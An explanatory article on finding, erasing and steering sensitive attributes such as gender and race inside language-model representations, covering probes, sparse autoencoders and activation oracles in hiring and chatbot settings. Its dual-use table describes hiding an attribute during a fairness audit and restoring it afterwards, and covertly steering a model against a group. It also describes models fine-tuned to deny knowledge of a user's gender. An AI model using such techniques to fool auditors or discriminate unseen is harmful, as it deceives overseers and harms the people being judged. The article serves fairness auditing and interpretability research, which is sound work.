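# Locating Sensitive Attributes Inside AI Models: Erasure, Auditing and Misuse

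## What is being located, and the uses it serves

An AI model turns a text about a person into lists of numbers, which often carry information about the person's gender, ethnicity or other traits, including traits the text never states. Researchers have developed methods for finding where in the numbers such a trait is encoded. Developers can use these methods to make a model fairer or to check what drives its decisions. The same methods can help someone profile people or hide discrimination from an inspector.

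In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models screen anonymised résumés from the information technology field. They added one line to each résumé, listing membership of a college's alumni tech network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, on some copies, and Georgetown or Emory, both predominantly white, on others. No copy mentioned race, but the models still favoured one set of candidates over the other. Karvonen and Marks had used a separate collection of synthetic texts to work out how the models' internal numbers differ between Black and white people. When they neutralised that difference inside the models, most of the gap between the colleges disappeared. They acknowledge that a college also signals prestige and region. But a correction built from other texts about race should do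 little to a gap caused by prestige, so the college line probably shifted the numbers much as a Black or a white name would.

Anyone who finds such a difference can read it to learn which group the model's internal numbers for a candidate resemble. They can also remove it, as Karvonen and Marks did, so that the numbers no longer differ by group, or set it so that the model treats a Morehouse candidate's résumé as if it came from an Emory candidate.

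### Representations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of processing stages called layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations, which is the token's representation at that layer. Gemma 2B Instruct, a small Google model, has 18 layers with 2,048 numbers each, or nearly 37,000 numbers per token.

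Suppose a model represents each résumé with two numbers instead of 2,048, so that each résumé is a point on graph paper. Say the Howard and Morehouse résumés average (4, 5) and the Georgetown and Emory résumés average (1, 1). The arrow from the second average to the first is a direction. It runs three squares right and four squares up, so its length is five. The attribute is held in a weighted combination of the two numbers, not in either one alone.

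Suppose a new résumé is at (5, 4). To read its attribute, we find its position along the arrow. Scaled to length one, the arrow is (0.6, 0.8), so the position is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. The two group averages are at 6.4 and 1.4 on the same scale, so this résumé resembles the first group. To remove the attribute, we slide every point parallel to the arrow until all of them have the same position, such as the midpoint, 3.9. This moves the new résumé to (3.62, 2.16). To set the attribute to the other group's value, we slide the résumé down to 1.4 instead, which puts it at (2.12, 0.16). Its position at right angles to the arrow is 1.6 throughout, so if the model encodes years of experience in that direction, both edits preserve it.

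A probe is a small classifier that predicts the attribute from a model's representations. Concept erasure removes the attribute from those representations. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines the goal of erasure as guardedness, meaning that no classifier of a stated kind can predict the attribute better than a guess that is the same for everybody. Steering changes a representation while the model is in use, so that the model behaves as if the attribute had another value.

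Real models are more complicated than the two-number model. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave Gemma applicant profiles whose names suggested a race. Their edits worked best on a "race subspace", a set of directions edited together, which had 500 of the representation's 2,048 dimensions. To set race, they replaced the part of one applicant's representation in the subspace with the same part of another applicant's. To remove race, they averaged that part across applicants or deleted it. The choice between averaging and deleting can matter. Karvonen and Marks found that moving every position along the direction to zero left some Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, while moving it to the midpoint did not. The two-number model suggests one possible reason. Zero would put the new résumé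 at (1.28, −0.96), far from both groups and so from anything the later layers normally handle.

### Sensitive attributes and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a personal trait that law or ethics gives special protection, such as gender, ethnicity, religion or health. The obvious way to keep a model from using one is to delete it from the input. *Bias in Bios* (2019), a study of classifiers that predict a person's occupation from a short biography, gives a standard method, which is to delete the first name and eleven gendered words (the pronouns and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms).

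In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) applied a slightly longer deletion list to the same biographies and then probed the model's representations for gender. The probe identified the person's gender 90.7% of the time without the deletions and still did so 68.8% of the time with them, compared with about 50% by chance.

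The remaining signal comes from proxies, apparently neutral features that correlate with the attribute. When Orgad and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on biographies of nurses, "midwife" was among the strongest signs of a woman and "emergency" and "forces" among the strongest signs of a man. A model computes its representation from the whole text, so whatever the remaining words imply about gender can end up in the representation.

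A résumé can still reveal an applicant's gender after names, gendered words and hobbies are removed. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) drew on 709,000 résumés sent to American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported gender. It paired men's and women's résumés with similar experience, degrees and skills, so that a classifier could not just rely on who does which job. A word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.85 on the full text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and 0.75 after the removals. BigBird, a stronger language model built for long documents, scored 0.82 on the same cleaned text, so it detected signs of gender that the word-based classifier missed.

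Parasurama and Sedoc had to delete the 40,000 most gender-predictive features to lower BigBird's gender score to 0.54. A model that predicted which applicants got a callback began to lose accuracy once the gender score fell below about 0.7, because words that reveal gender also describe qualifications. The 0.54 may also make the method look more effective than it was, since they did not retrain BigBird after each round of deletions, and a new classifier might have found signals that the old one ignored.

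Language models can also infer ethnicity from proxies. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote nameless résumés for the Singapore job market and added languages, hobbies, volunteering and school activities typical of a group, such as membership of a kompang ensemble (a Malay drum group). Models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with scores of 0.911 to 0.980 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, with 1 as perfect). For Gemini 3 Flash, removing all the markers cut the ethnicity score from 0.972 to 0.130, but removing all except languages changed it little. These scores are close to a ceiling, since Tan and colleagues chose the markers for being recognisable and real applicants' résumés are less clear-cut.

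In German, the signal can persist even when it is much fainter to a human reader. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write résumés from 30 real job-seeker profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles, turning *Beraterin* (a female consultant) into *Berater*. A word-based classifier could still reliably tell which résumés had started from a woman's name, because the language model had chosen differently among equivalent, formally neutral words. Whether a name was German or Turkish left a much weaker trace, so a result for one attribute is a poor guide to another.

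A model can discriminate using only proxies for a sensitive attribute. Leininger and colleagues give the example of a screening tool that Amazon trained on its past hiring data, which came mostly from men. The tool learned to penalize terms more common on women's résumés, and Amazon dropped it.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

The practice of finding an attribute's direction and removing it began with word embeddings, fixed tables that assign each word a single list of numbers. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a widely used table built from Google News articles, with 300 numbers per word. Subtracting one word's numbers from another's in such tables captures how the words are related, so *man* minus *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*. In the Google News table, it was also close to *computer programmer*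 minus *homemaker*.

They took ten pairs of words, among them *she* and *he* or *daughter* and *son*, and subtracted one word of each pair from the other. A single direction, which they labelled *g*, accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences. For a word *w* that ought to be neutral, such as *nurse*, they measured its component along *g*, subtracted it, and rescaled what was left to length one:

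$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{w - (w \cdot g)\,g}{\lVert w - (w \cdot g)\,g \rVert}$$

Words that are gendered by definition, such as *grandmother*, kept their gender component. Crowd workers judged 19% of the table's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotypes before the change and 6% after it. The table had completed "he is to doctor as she is to …" with *nurse*, and now completed it with *physician*. Scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy barely changed. Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler version, which removed gender from the table altogether.

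*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* located a gender direction in word embeddings in order to remove it. The same direction also ranks occupations from the *he* end (maestro, skipper) to the *she* end (homemaker, nurse), and this ranking correlated at 0.51 with how stereotyped people judged the occupations to be.

The 2016 method does very little to hide an applicant's gender. When Parasurama and Sedoc swapped the corrected word table into one of their résumé classifiers, its score went from 0.68 to 0.67. Bolukbasi and colleagues had set out to correct stereotypes attached to single words, not to hide a person's gender in a whole document.

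### Dual use

"Dual use" means different things in different fields. In EU export law, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, it covers items with both civil and military uses. In biology, the worry is that a technology meant to benefit people might also be used for bioterrorism, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* cites a broader proposal that includes accidents. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) defines dual use in language technology as the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts developed without harmful intent. This definition excludes unintended side effects and tools whose main purpose is harmful.

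A tool for locating attributes is dual-use, in the narrower sense used here, if its protective and harmful uses need the same capability. The same computation removes gender from a hiring model whether a developer wants fairer decisions or wants to get past an inspection, so nobody can build a version that does only the first. A debiasing method that fails despite good intentions is defective rather than dual-use. A shared capability also doesn't show that anybody will misuse it. Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, argues that whether something counts as dual-use should depend on whether people are actually able and willing to put it to bad ends, since a mere possibility is too easy to find. How much these tools add to what a wrongdoer could do anyway is a separate dispute.

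| Operation | Protective use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Check whether a screening model's representations separate applicants by ethnicity | Profile people by traits they never disclosed |
| Remove | Keep a hiring model from drawing on race | Hide the attribute during a fairness audit and restore it afterwards |
| Set | Swap the attribute and see whether the decision changes | Make the model treat a chosen group worse, with nothing visible in its instructions |

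Researchers who build such tools recognise both their benefits and their risks. The impact statement in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) lists bias detection among the benefits of seeing inside a model, and malicious manipulation and the exposure of private training data among the risks. In 2022, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed language-technology researchers, including some who worked on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models. This group named manipulation and ethics washing (making a show of ethical conduct without practising it) as the likely misuses of their work. They rated their field's vulnerability to misuse at 3.0 out of 5, among the lower scores. The survey had only 48 complete responses across all fields, so the list of misuses is more informative than the rating.

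### Who can do what

All three operations need access to the model's activations. The developer who trained the model has this access, and so does the host of an open-weight model, meaning anyone who downloads a model with public parameters and runs it on their own machines. A host can edit representations without anyone's permission, and customers see only the answers. An outside auditor, such as a regulator or an academic, may see only the model's inputs and outputs. Karvonen and Marks, for example, measured bias in the commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash from their outputs, but edited representations only in open models from the Gemma and Mistral families.

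An attacker is anyone who uses these tools against the people the data describe. The attacker may be an outsider who has obtained stored representations, or a developer or host who already has access to them.

The person described usually has the least access. In hiring, the employer uses the model and the applicant has no access to it. In a chatbot conversation, however, the person described is the user. The user model is what the model's representations imply about that person. TalkTuner, an interface discussed in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), displays the user model to the person it describes and lets them change it.

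## How an attribute is found in a representation

TalkTuner shows people a chatbot's internal model of them, including attributes such as age and gender. It reads these attributes from the chatbot's activations with linear probes, the most common way to find an attribute in a representation. Researchers also compare average activations between groups, break activations into parts with sparse autoencoders, and train language models to describe activations in words. These methods differ in the labelled examples they need and in how easily a good score can mislead.

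### Linear probes and the first user models

To build a linear probe, a researcher first collects texts by or about people whose attribute is known. The researcher runs each text through the model and records the representation *h* at one layer, either for a single token or averaged over several. For an attribute with two values, the probe is usually a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

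Here *p* is the probability that the person belongs to the first group, *w* holds one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and the function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels, without changing the model. The researcher then tests the probe on texts it was not trained on. Since *w* has as many numbers as the representation, it is also a direction that can be used to set the attribute.

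ChatGPT once addressed a user in Portuguese with masculine forms, then switched to a feminine adjective after the user mentioned wearing a dress. Viégas and Wattenberg (2024), in *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, take this as a hint that chatbots have an internal model of the user. They and their colleagues at Harvard searched for such a model and reported the results in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen et al., 2024), the founding study of user models. They also had a practical reason to look, because earlier research suggested that chatbots may give worse answers to users who seem less educated.

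To get conversations with users whose traits they knew, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. This produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per attribute. They then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open-weight chatbot from Meta.

One study used two kinds of probe to detect a user's attributes from a chatbot's activations. For reading probes, the researchers added a prompt about the attribute to the end of the conversation and recorded the activations there. For control probes, they recorded the activations at the end of the user's own message, just before the chatbot replies. Reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute, and control probes 91% to 96%. A prompt about the user's gender may lead the model to work out the gender on the spot, so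 a reading probe measures what the model can infer when prompted. A control probe is closer to measuring what the model represents in an ordinary conversation.

Researchers steered the chatbot by adding a probe's direction to its activations while it wrote a reply. In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user in Boston asks how best to get to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to middle, the chatbot mentioned plenty of airlines with direct or connecting flights, but when the status was set to low, it replied that there were no direct flights.

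TalkTuner updates its readings of the four attributes in real time, and when a user overrides one, it steers the chatbot towards the chosen value. In a study with 19 participants, people used the dashboard to uncover biased answers and felt more in control. The dashboard also made them more distrustful, and five felt some discomfort. One participant said of the user model, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". *What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reported similar directions in several other open-weight chatbots, with evidence that these directions affect the replies.

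### The difference between group means

The arrow between two group averages is an even simpler way to find an attribute. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

where μ⁺ is the average representation of the texts that have a property and μ⁻ the average of those that lack it. This needs labelled texts, as a probe does, but no training. If the texts come in pairs that differ only in the attribute, the subtraction cancels whatever the two texts share.

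A trained probe and a difference of means usually point in different directions. In the two-number model of résumés, the group averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), so the difference of means is (3, 4). If the first number has a standard deviation of 1 within each group and the second has a standard deviation of 2, a trained probe will give less weight to the noisier second number. If the scatter is also bell-shaped and the two numbers vary independently, the probe's direction will be close to (3, 1). It will classify about 96% of résumés correctly, compared with 93% for the difference of means.

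But the classifier's direction is worse for setting the attribute. Suppose we move a résumé from the first group's average along (3, 1) until the classifier scores it like an average member of the second group. It ends up at (0.1, 3.7), far from the second group's average. Moving it along (3, 4) instead takes it exactly to that average.

Bajwa and Poesio looked for this gap between reading and steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception and awareness of high stakes, while the difference of means was better at steering them. The pattern reversed for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), partly because of the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection. Bajwa and Poesio did not test personal attributes, but Chen and colleagues had found something similar with their two kinds of probe. Their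 control probes classified less accurately but steered better.

### How much the words alone give away

An accuracy of 97% sounds impressive next to a chance level of 33%. But if the conversations are full of clues, any classifier can reach it, with or without a language model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore proposes two other reference points. The floor is the best score attainable from simple features of the input, such as counts of words. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the full input, and the gap between them is the headroom. Suppose the target is a number *T*, and write *O* for the simple features and *I* for the full input. The floor *F* and the ceiling *C* are then

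$$F = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid O])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad C = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid I])}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

Here E[*T* | *O*] is the best possible prediction of *T* from the simple features, so *F* is the share of the target's variation that such predictions capture. *C* is the same share for predictions from the full input, and the headroom is *C* − *F*. If a probe on the representation scores *S* on the same scale, its normalised score *U* is the part of the headroom it recovers:

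$$U = \frac{S - F}{C - F}$$

A probe scores 0 if it does only as well as the simple features and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. For categorical attributes, Garg uses accuracy instead of these shares and sets the ceiling to 1.

A representation can't contain more information about a user than the text it comes from, so an unlimited classifier could in principle recover from the text anything a probe finds in the representation. The floor is still a useful baseline because it uses simple features and a classifier that learns only from the probe's own training data. Any performance above the floor comes from the model, through knowledge from its training or through its computation on the text.

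Garg used weighted counts of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters to calculate floors for the conversations that Chen and colleagues released.

| Attribute | Chance | Floor | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

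For gender, the reading probe's normalised score is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. Because the floor is so close to 1, that score reflects only two points of accuracy, which may be noise. All four control probes are below the floor, and all four reading probes are within its 95% confidence interval, so counting words and characters works as well as reading the activations.

The role-played users' turns contain the clues. From those turns alone, the word classifier reaches a baseline accuracy of 0.91 to 0.98. Some of the signal comes from the writing style of the model that played the user. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

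The probe scores therefore cannot establish that Llama-2-Chat has a user model. Garg adds that they don't show it lacks one either, because testing that would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the attribute. The steering results are separate evidence, which a floor does not affect.

Headroom can also vanish because the ceiling drops. If a user only asks for a pasta recipe, even the full text reveals almost nothing about the user's age, and no probe can do well. A probe may therefore score lower on new data only because the new data contain less information about the attribute. Garg shows this with small models trained on a statistical task whose ceiling can be calculated exactly. One probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on new data, but the probe still recovered about 80% of the headroom because the ceiling had fallen too.

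Some published probes score far higher than a classifier that uses only the words in the text. Garg re-examined probes that other researchers had trained to separate true statements from false ones, using comparisons between numbers, and had then tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a word classifier trained and tested in the same way scored 0.49, which is about chance. Wording learned from number comparisons doesn't help with translations, so the probes must have picked up something that the model had computed.

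Viégas and Wattenberg's probe classifies someone who writes "I own a Rolls-Royce" as wealthy, but it might be responding to the car's name rather than to the user. To test this, they compared sentences like "I have a Kia car" with sentences like "George told me his friend has a Kia car", using brands from Kia up to Rolls-Royce. A probe that responds only to the brand should give the same readings in both cases, while a probe for the user's own status should react mainly to the first. They took the results as support for the idea that the language model has a model of its user. That is encouraging, but the test covers only one kind of clue to one attribute, and a classifier that counts word pairs could also distinguish "I have" from "friend has".

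### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and group means can only find an attribute that somebody has thought to label. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns recurring directions from activations without any labels. It rewrites each representation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each *d_i* is a direction called a feature, *f_i* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. The dictionary has more features than *h* has numbers, but training keeps nearly all the *f_i* at zero for any one token.

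Training produces features without labels, so researchers collect the words that activate each feature most strongly and have a language model write a label for it. Someone looking for a gender feature then searches the labels. Training the autoencoders takes a lot of data. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) gives a figure of around a billion activations for the public autoencoders that cover Google's Gemma 2 models. Anyone can download those, but a researcher studying a model without public autoencoders has to train new ones.

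According to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, autoencoders can in principle reveal things that nobody knew to look for. An auditor checking only for gender and ethnicity might find a feature for religion. But an autoencoder may have no clean feature for the attribute the auditor cares about, or may spread that attribute over many features.

### Decoders that answer in words

An Activation Oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to study. They run a text through the original model and record its activations. They then write a question for the oracle, with one placeholder token for each recorded activation, and add the activations to the oracle's own at those positions:

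$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Here *h_i* is the oracle's activation at placeholder *i*, and *v_i* is the recorded activation. The formula rescales *v_i* to the length of *h_i* so that activations from any layer can be used, whatever their original length.

An untrained copy does badly at this, so Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. In most of them, the oracle had to give the words before or after the recorded activations. The rest were questions about the instructions the original model had received and yes/no questions about a text. One of the seven sets of yes/no questions was about gender, so the training used gender labels, but a person using the finished oracle needs none and just types a question. Training took about 12 hours on a single H100 graphics processor for Gemma-2-9B, and the researchers released the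 trained oracles for open models.

Researchers tested whether an oracle can reveal a user's gender, using versions of Gemma that other researchers had fine-tuned to treat the user as a man or as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They prompted these models with questions such as "What gender do you have on file for me?", which the models answered without revealing the gender. They then passed the models' activations to the oracle and instructed it to answer only "Male" or "Female". The oracle outperformed all earlier methods that work from a model's internals. The prompts contain no clue to the user's gender, so a classifier that used only the words in the prompts could do no better than chance. The result therefore avoids the problem that Garg found in the user-model probes.

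Balasubramanian and Feizi then ran several methods on the same fine-tuned models. The oracle was right 91% of the time and the sparse autoencoder 72%. The autoencoder did no better than chance unless they first discarded every feature whose label did not mention gender. A difference of means did best, at 94%. A language-model agent wrote 25 contrasting sentences for it, and the researchers measured how far fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations along the resulting direction. For a single attribute with two values, a method that needs neither a large labelled data set nor a trained decoder can work as well as any other.

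These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only one "male" and one "female" model, and the several hundred prompts test those same two models repeatedly. The models' creators also trained the gender in deliberately. A model may represent a gender that it infers from a few remarks much more weakly.

Oracles do worse on more detailed facts about people. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 fictional people, prompted them with a name, and asked the oracle for details such as the person's country of origin. It was right about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. They did not train the oracle to express uncertainty, so its wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

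An oracle learns from questions to which researchers already know the answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do without such questions by training two language models together. The verbaliser turns an activation into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

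$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(\mathrm{AV}(h)) \rVert^2$$

The verbaliser (AV) turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor (AR) tries to recover the activation from that text. The more of the activation it recovers, the higher the reward for the text. If a model encodes a user's gender strongly enough, mentioning gender should therefore raise the reward, even though nobody has labelled it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the texts do mention traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. The trained autoencoders recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

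In one case, the method detected a model's mistaken belief about a user. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language, such as Russian. The method's texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of Russian. One message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The researchers used the texts to trace the problem to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

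Researchers can also use a natural language autoencoder for steering. They edit the text, reconstruct an activation from each version, and add the difference to the model's activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. An edit from "woman" to "man" would follow the same steps, though they do not report trying one.

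The main weakness of the texts is that they can contain invented details. For example, a text describing a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentioned. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Invented details are a serious problem for sensitive attributes, because readers cannot tell from the text alone whether a statement about someone's ethnicity is a finding or a plausible guess.

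### When the probe makes the inference itself

A powerful decoder can mislead by predicting an attribute that the model itself has not inferred. Anthropic gives the example of a chatbot that has registered several facts about a user, each more common among Irish people, but has not combined them into a prediction that the user is Irish. A decoder trained to predict demographics may learn to combine the facts itself. Its answer would be correct, but only the decoder would have made the prediction. A decoder might also recover the original text from the activations and then guess from the words, as any reader could.

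A probe with many adjustable parameters can learn to work out the attribute itself instead of reading it from the representation. A linear probe is less able to do this because it can only add up weighted numbers, but with thousands of weights it can still memorise a good deal of its training data.

Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher keeps the inputs but replaces the real labels with random ones that stay fixed for each recurring item. For example, a probe might predict ethnicity from résumés that each name one of 40 colleges. For the control task, the researcher tosses a coin for each college and labels all its résumés with the result. The model cannot have encoded the coin tosses, so if the probe still predicts them on new résumés, it has memorised the colleges. A score of 95% on ethnicity is little evidence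 about the model if the probe also scores 90% on the coin tosses. If it scores only 55% on them, the ethnicity score is much better evidence that the representation itself groups the colleges.

A control task shows whether a probe is so powerful that it can learn random labels, and a floor shows whether the data are so easy that counting words is enough to predict the attribute. A modest linear probe could fail to learn random labels, as it should, and still predict the attribute no better than word counts do.

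Simple probes can miss information that a model encodes. Garg also re-examined a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, in which players turn over each other's discs. A linear probe trained to label each square as black, white or empty scored 0.74, below the 0.80 baseline obtained by knowing who placed each disc and ignoring whether it was later turned over. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, a linear probe scored 0.99. The model encoded the board relative to that player. A failed probe for ethnicity or class may likewise mean that the researcher's categories don't match the model's.

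### What it takes to say that "the model encodes X at layer L"

The hardest part of showing that Llama-2-Chat encodes a user's gender at layer 20, for example, is finding suitable conversations. They must contain enough evidence for a good reader to infer the user's gender, but not in words that a simple classifier could have learned from the training set. One way is to train the probe on people discussing their work and test it on different people discussing their holidays. A word classifier trained and tested on the same split then gives the floor, the baseline for judging the probe's score. If the floor is still 0.9, the researcher needs other data. Garg recommends choosing the classifier's simple features before looking at any probe scores. If no single choice is clearly right, the researcher should report several floors, from the crudest features to the richest.

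Comparing a representation alone with the floor can understate the new information it adds if it has also discarded some of the wording. In conditional probing, the researcher avoids this by training one classifier on the simple features and another on the simple features together with the representation, then measuring the gain. In the Othello model, adding the representation changed accuracy by −0.001 for the black-and-white labels and by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

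Because the claim is about the user's gender, the researcher also has to rule out that the probe detects the gender of anyone mentioned in the text. Comparing pairs such as "I am pregnant" and "my sister is pregnant" would help. If the probe gives the same reading for both, it responds to any woman in the text, whether or not she is the user.

The researcher also has to choose which layer to probe. Llama-2-Chat-13B has 40 layers, and the best of 40 scores will look good partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the layer on one set of conversations and report its score on another. A high score at layer 20 also doesn't show that the model works out gender there. Each layer adds to the representation it receives, so the information about gender may have come from an earlier layer or from the words themselves. To check, the researcher can run the same probe at every layer, starting with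 the initial word representations. Running the probe on a copy of the model with random weights also helps, since even untrained networks can support accurate probes.

If the result holds up under these checks and a control task, the researcher can say that a linear probe recovers the user's gender at layer 20 more accurately than the wording alone allows, though the chatbot may not use that information.

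## Whether the model uses what it encodes

Saying that a model "knows" a user's gender combines three claims. The first is that gender is decodable, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the model's representation. The second is that the model uses gender, meaning that changing the encoded value, and nothing else, changes the output. The third is that the encoded gender matches the person's actual gender. One of these claims can be true without another. For example, a probe may recover a user's gender from a chatbot that gives men and women the same answers, and a chatbot may address a man as a woman for a whole conversation.

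### How the claims come apart

In the two-number model of résumés, the attribute lies along the arrow (3, 4), and a résumé's position at right angles to the arrow encodes years of experience. If the model decides whom to interview from experience alone, moving a résumé along the arrow never changes the decision, so the attribute can be decoded but is not used. The decoded attribute can also be wrong. For example, the résumé at (5, 4) resembles the Howard and Morehouse group, but a Georgetown graduate could have written it.

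A model can also act on a false inference about a user that an auditor's probes miss. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that represented some English speakers as native Russian speakers answered them in Russian. An auditor who probed it only for gender would have missed this error. Any information about a user that changes a model's output must be somewhere in its activations, so some classifier could in principle find it. But a particular probe can fail, as the linear probe for black and white Othello discs did.

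A model can guess a user's attribute correctly without encoding anything about the user. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* that when someone asks Llama 3.1 for a third-person story about themselves, the main character is almost always female. Since a man would usually get a female character too, a correct guess for a woman doesn't show that the model encoded her gender.

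Whether a model uses what it encodes can also depend on the task. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found a direction for expertise by taking the difference between a model's mean activations on sentences by self-described experts, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and on sentences by beginners. A text's position along this direction is its expertise score. They had three small open models screen 111 résumés under names that suggested different races and genders. The expertise scores differed between groups, but the hiring rates did not differ significantly. Directly pushing Gemma-2-2B's activations along the direction, however, changed its decisions. Its hiring rate rose from 49.6% to 74.6% when pushed towards "expert" and fell to 24.8% when pushed towards "novice".

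One possible reason is that a small shift in the score changes the yes/no answer only for candidates near the borderline. Llama-3-8B hired 95.3% of candidates. The candidates it rejected often had higher expertise scores than those it accepted, so this direction explains little about how Llama decides. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests underestimate the associations inside a model. The Gemma results support this conclusion, but an internal difference harms an applicant only if some prompt makes it affect the model's decision.

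### Revealed beliefs

To check whether a readout matches what the model assumes about the user, and not just the facts about the user, researchers need separate evidence of the model's assumptions. Choi and colleagues, from the research lab Transluce, get this evidence from the model's behaviour, by continuing a conversation with a question whose answer depends on the attribute. If a user asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, the reply shows that the model assumes the user lives in Japan. Choi and colleagues call this a revealed belief, where "belief" means only a tendency to answer as if something were so.

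They sample *N* replies and show each one to another language model, the judge. The judge answers a multiple-choice question about which value of the attribute the reply assumes, with "none of the above" as an option. It answers *m* versions of the question, with the options in different orders. The probability of a value *a* is the average

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{judge}}(a \mid y_i, q_j)$$

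where *y_i* is a reply and *q_j* a version of the question. The revealed belief is the value with the highest probability.

A readout then has to pass two tests. It must be consistent, meaning it predicts the revealed belief. It must also give control, so that when researchers edit the activations until the readout changes from "female" to "male", the model's later replies should change too. A readout that is only consistent might track something that correlates with the model's behaviour without causing it. Chen and colleagues had run a similar check on their user models, tracing an attribute's effect from the input through the representation to the reply. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that passing both tests does not identify one "true" internal representation, which may not exist.

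Their readout is a decoder much like an Activation Oracle, trained to answer questions such as "What does the model think the user's gender is?" For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they built 78,964 synthetic training examples. Each combined a system prompt that revealed a trait, such as exercising a few times a month, with a user's question whose answer depended on that trait. They kept only examples in which Llama's reply reflected the trait. The decoder received activations from the user's question alone, so it could not read the trait directly from the system prompt.

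The hardest test used PRISM, a collection of real chatbot conversations whose participants had also completed a survey about themselves. Choi and colleagues asked Llama to write an imaginary Wikipedia infobox about each user and, separately, an obituary. They kept a conversation only if both texts implied the same gender. The decoder matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, while asking Llama directly gave the correct answer 56% of the time. The decoder matched the gender implied by the two texts 73% of the time.

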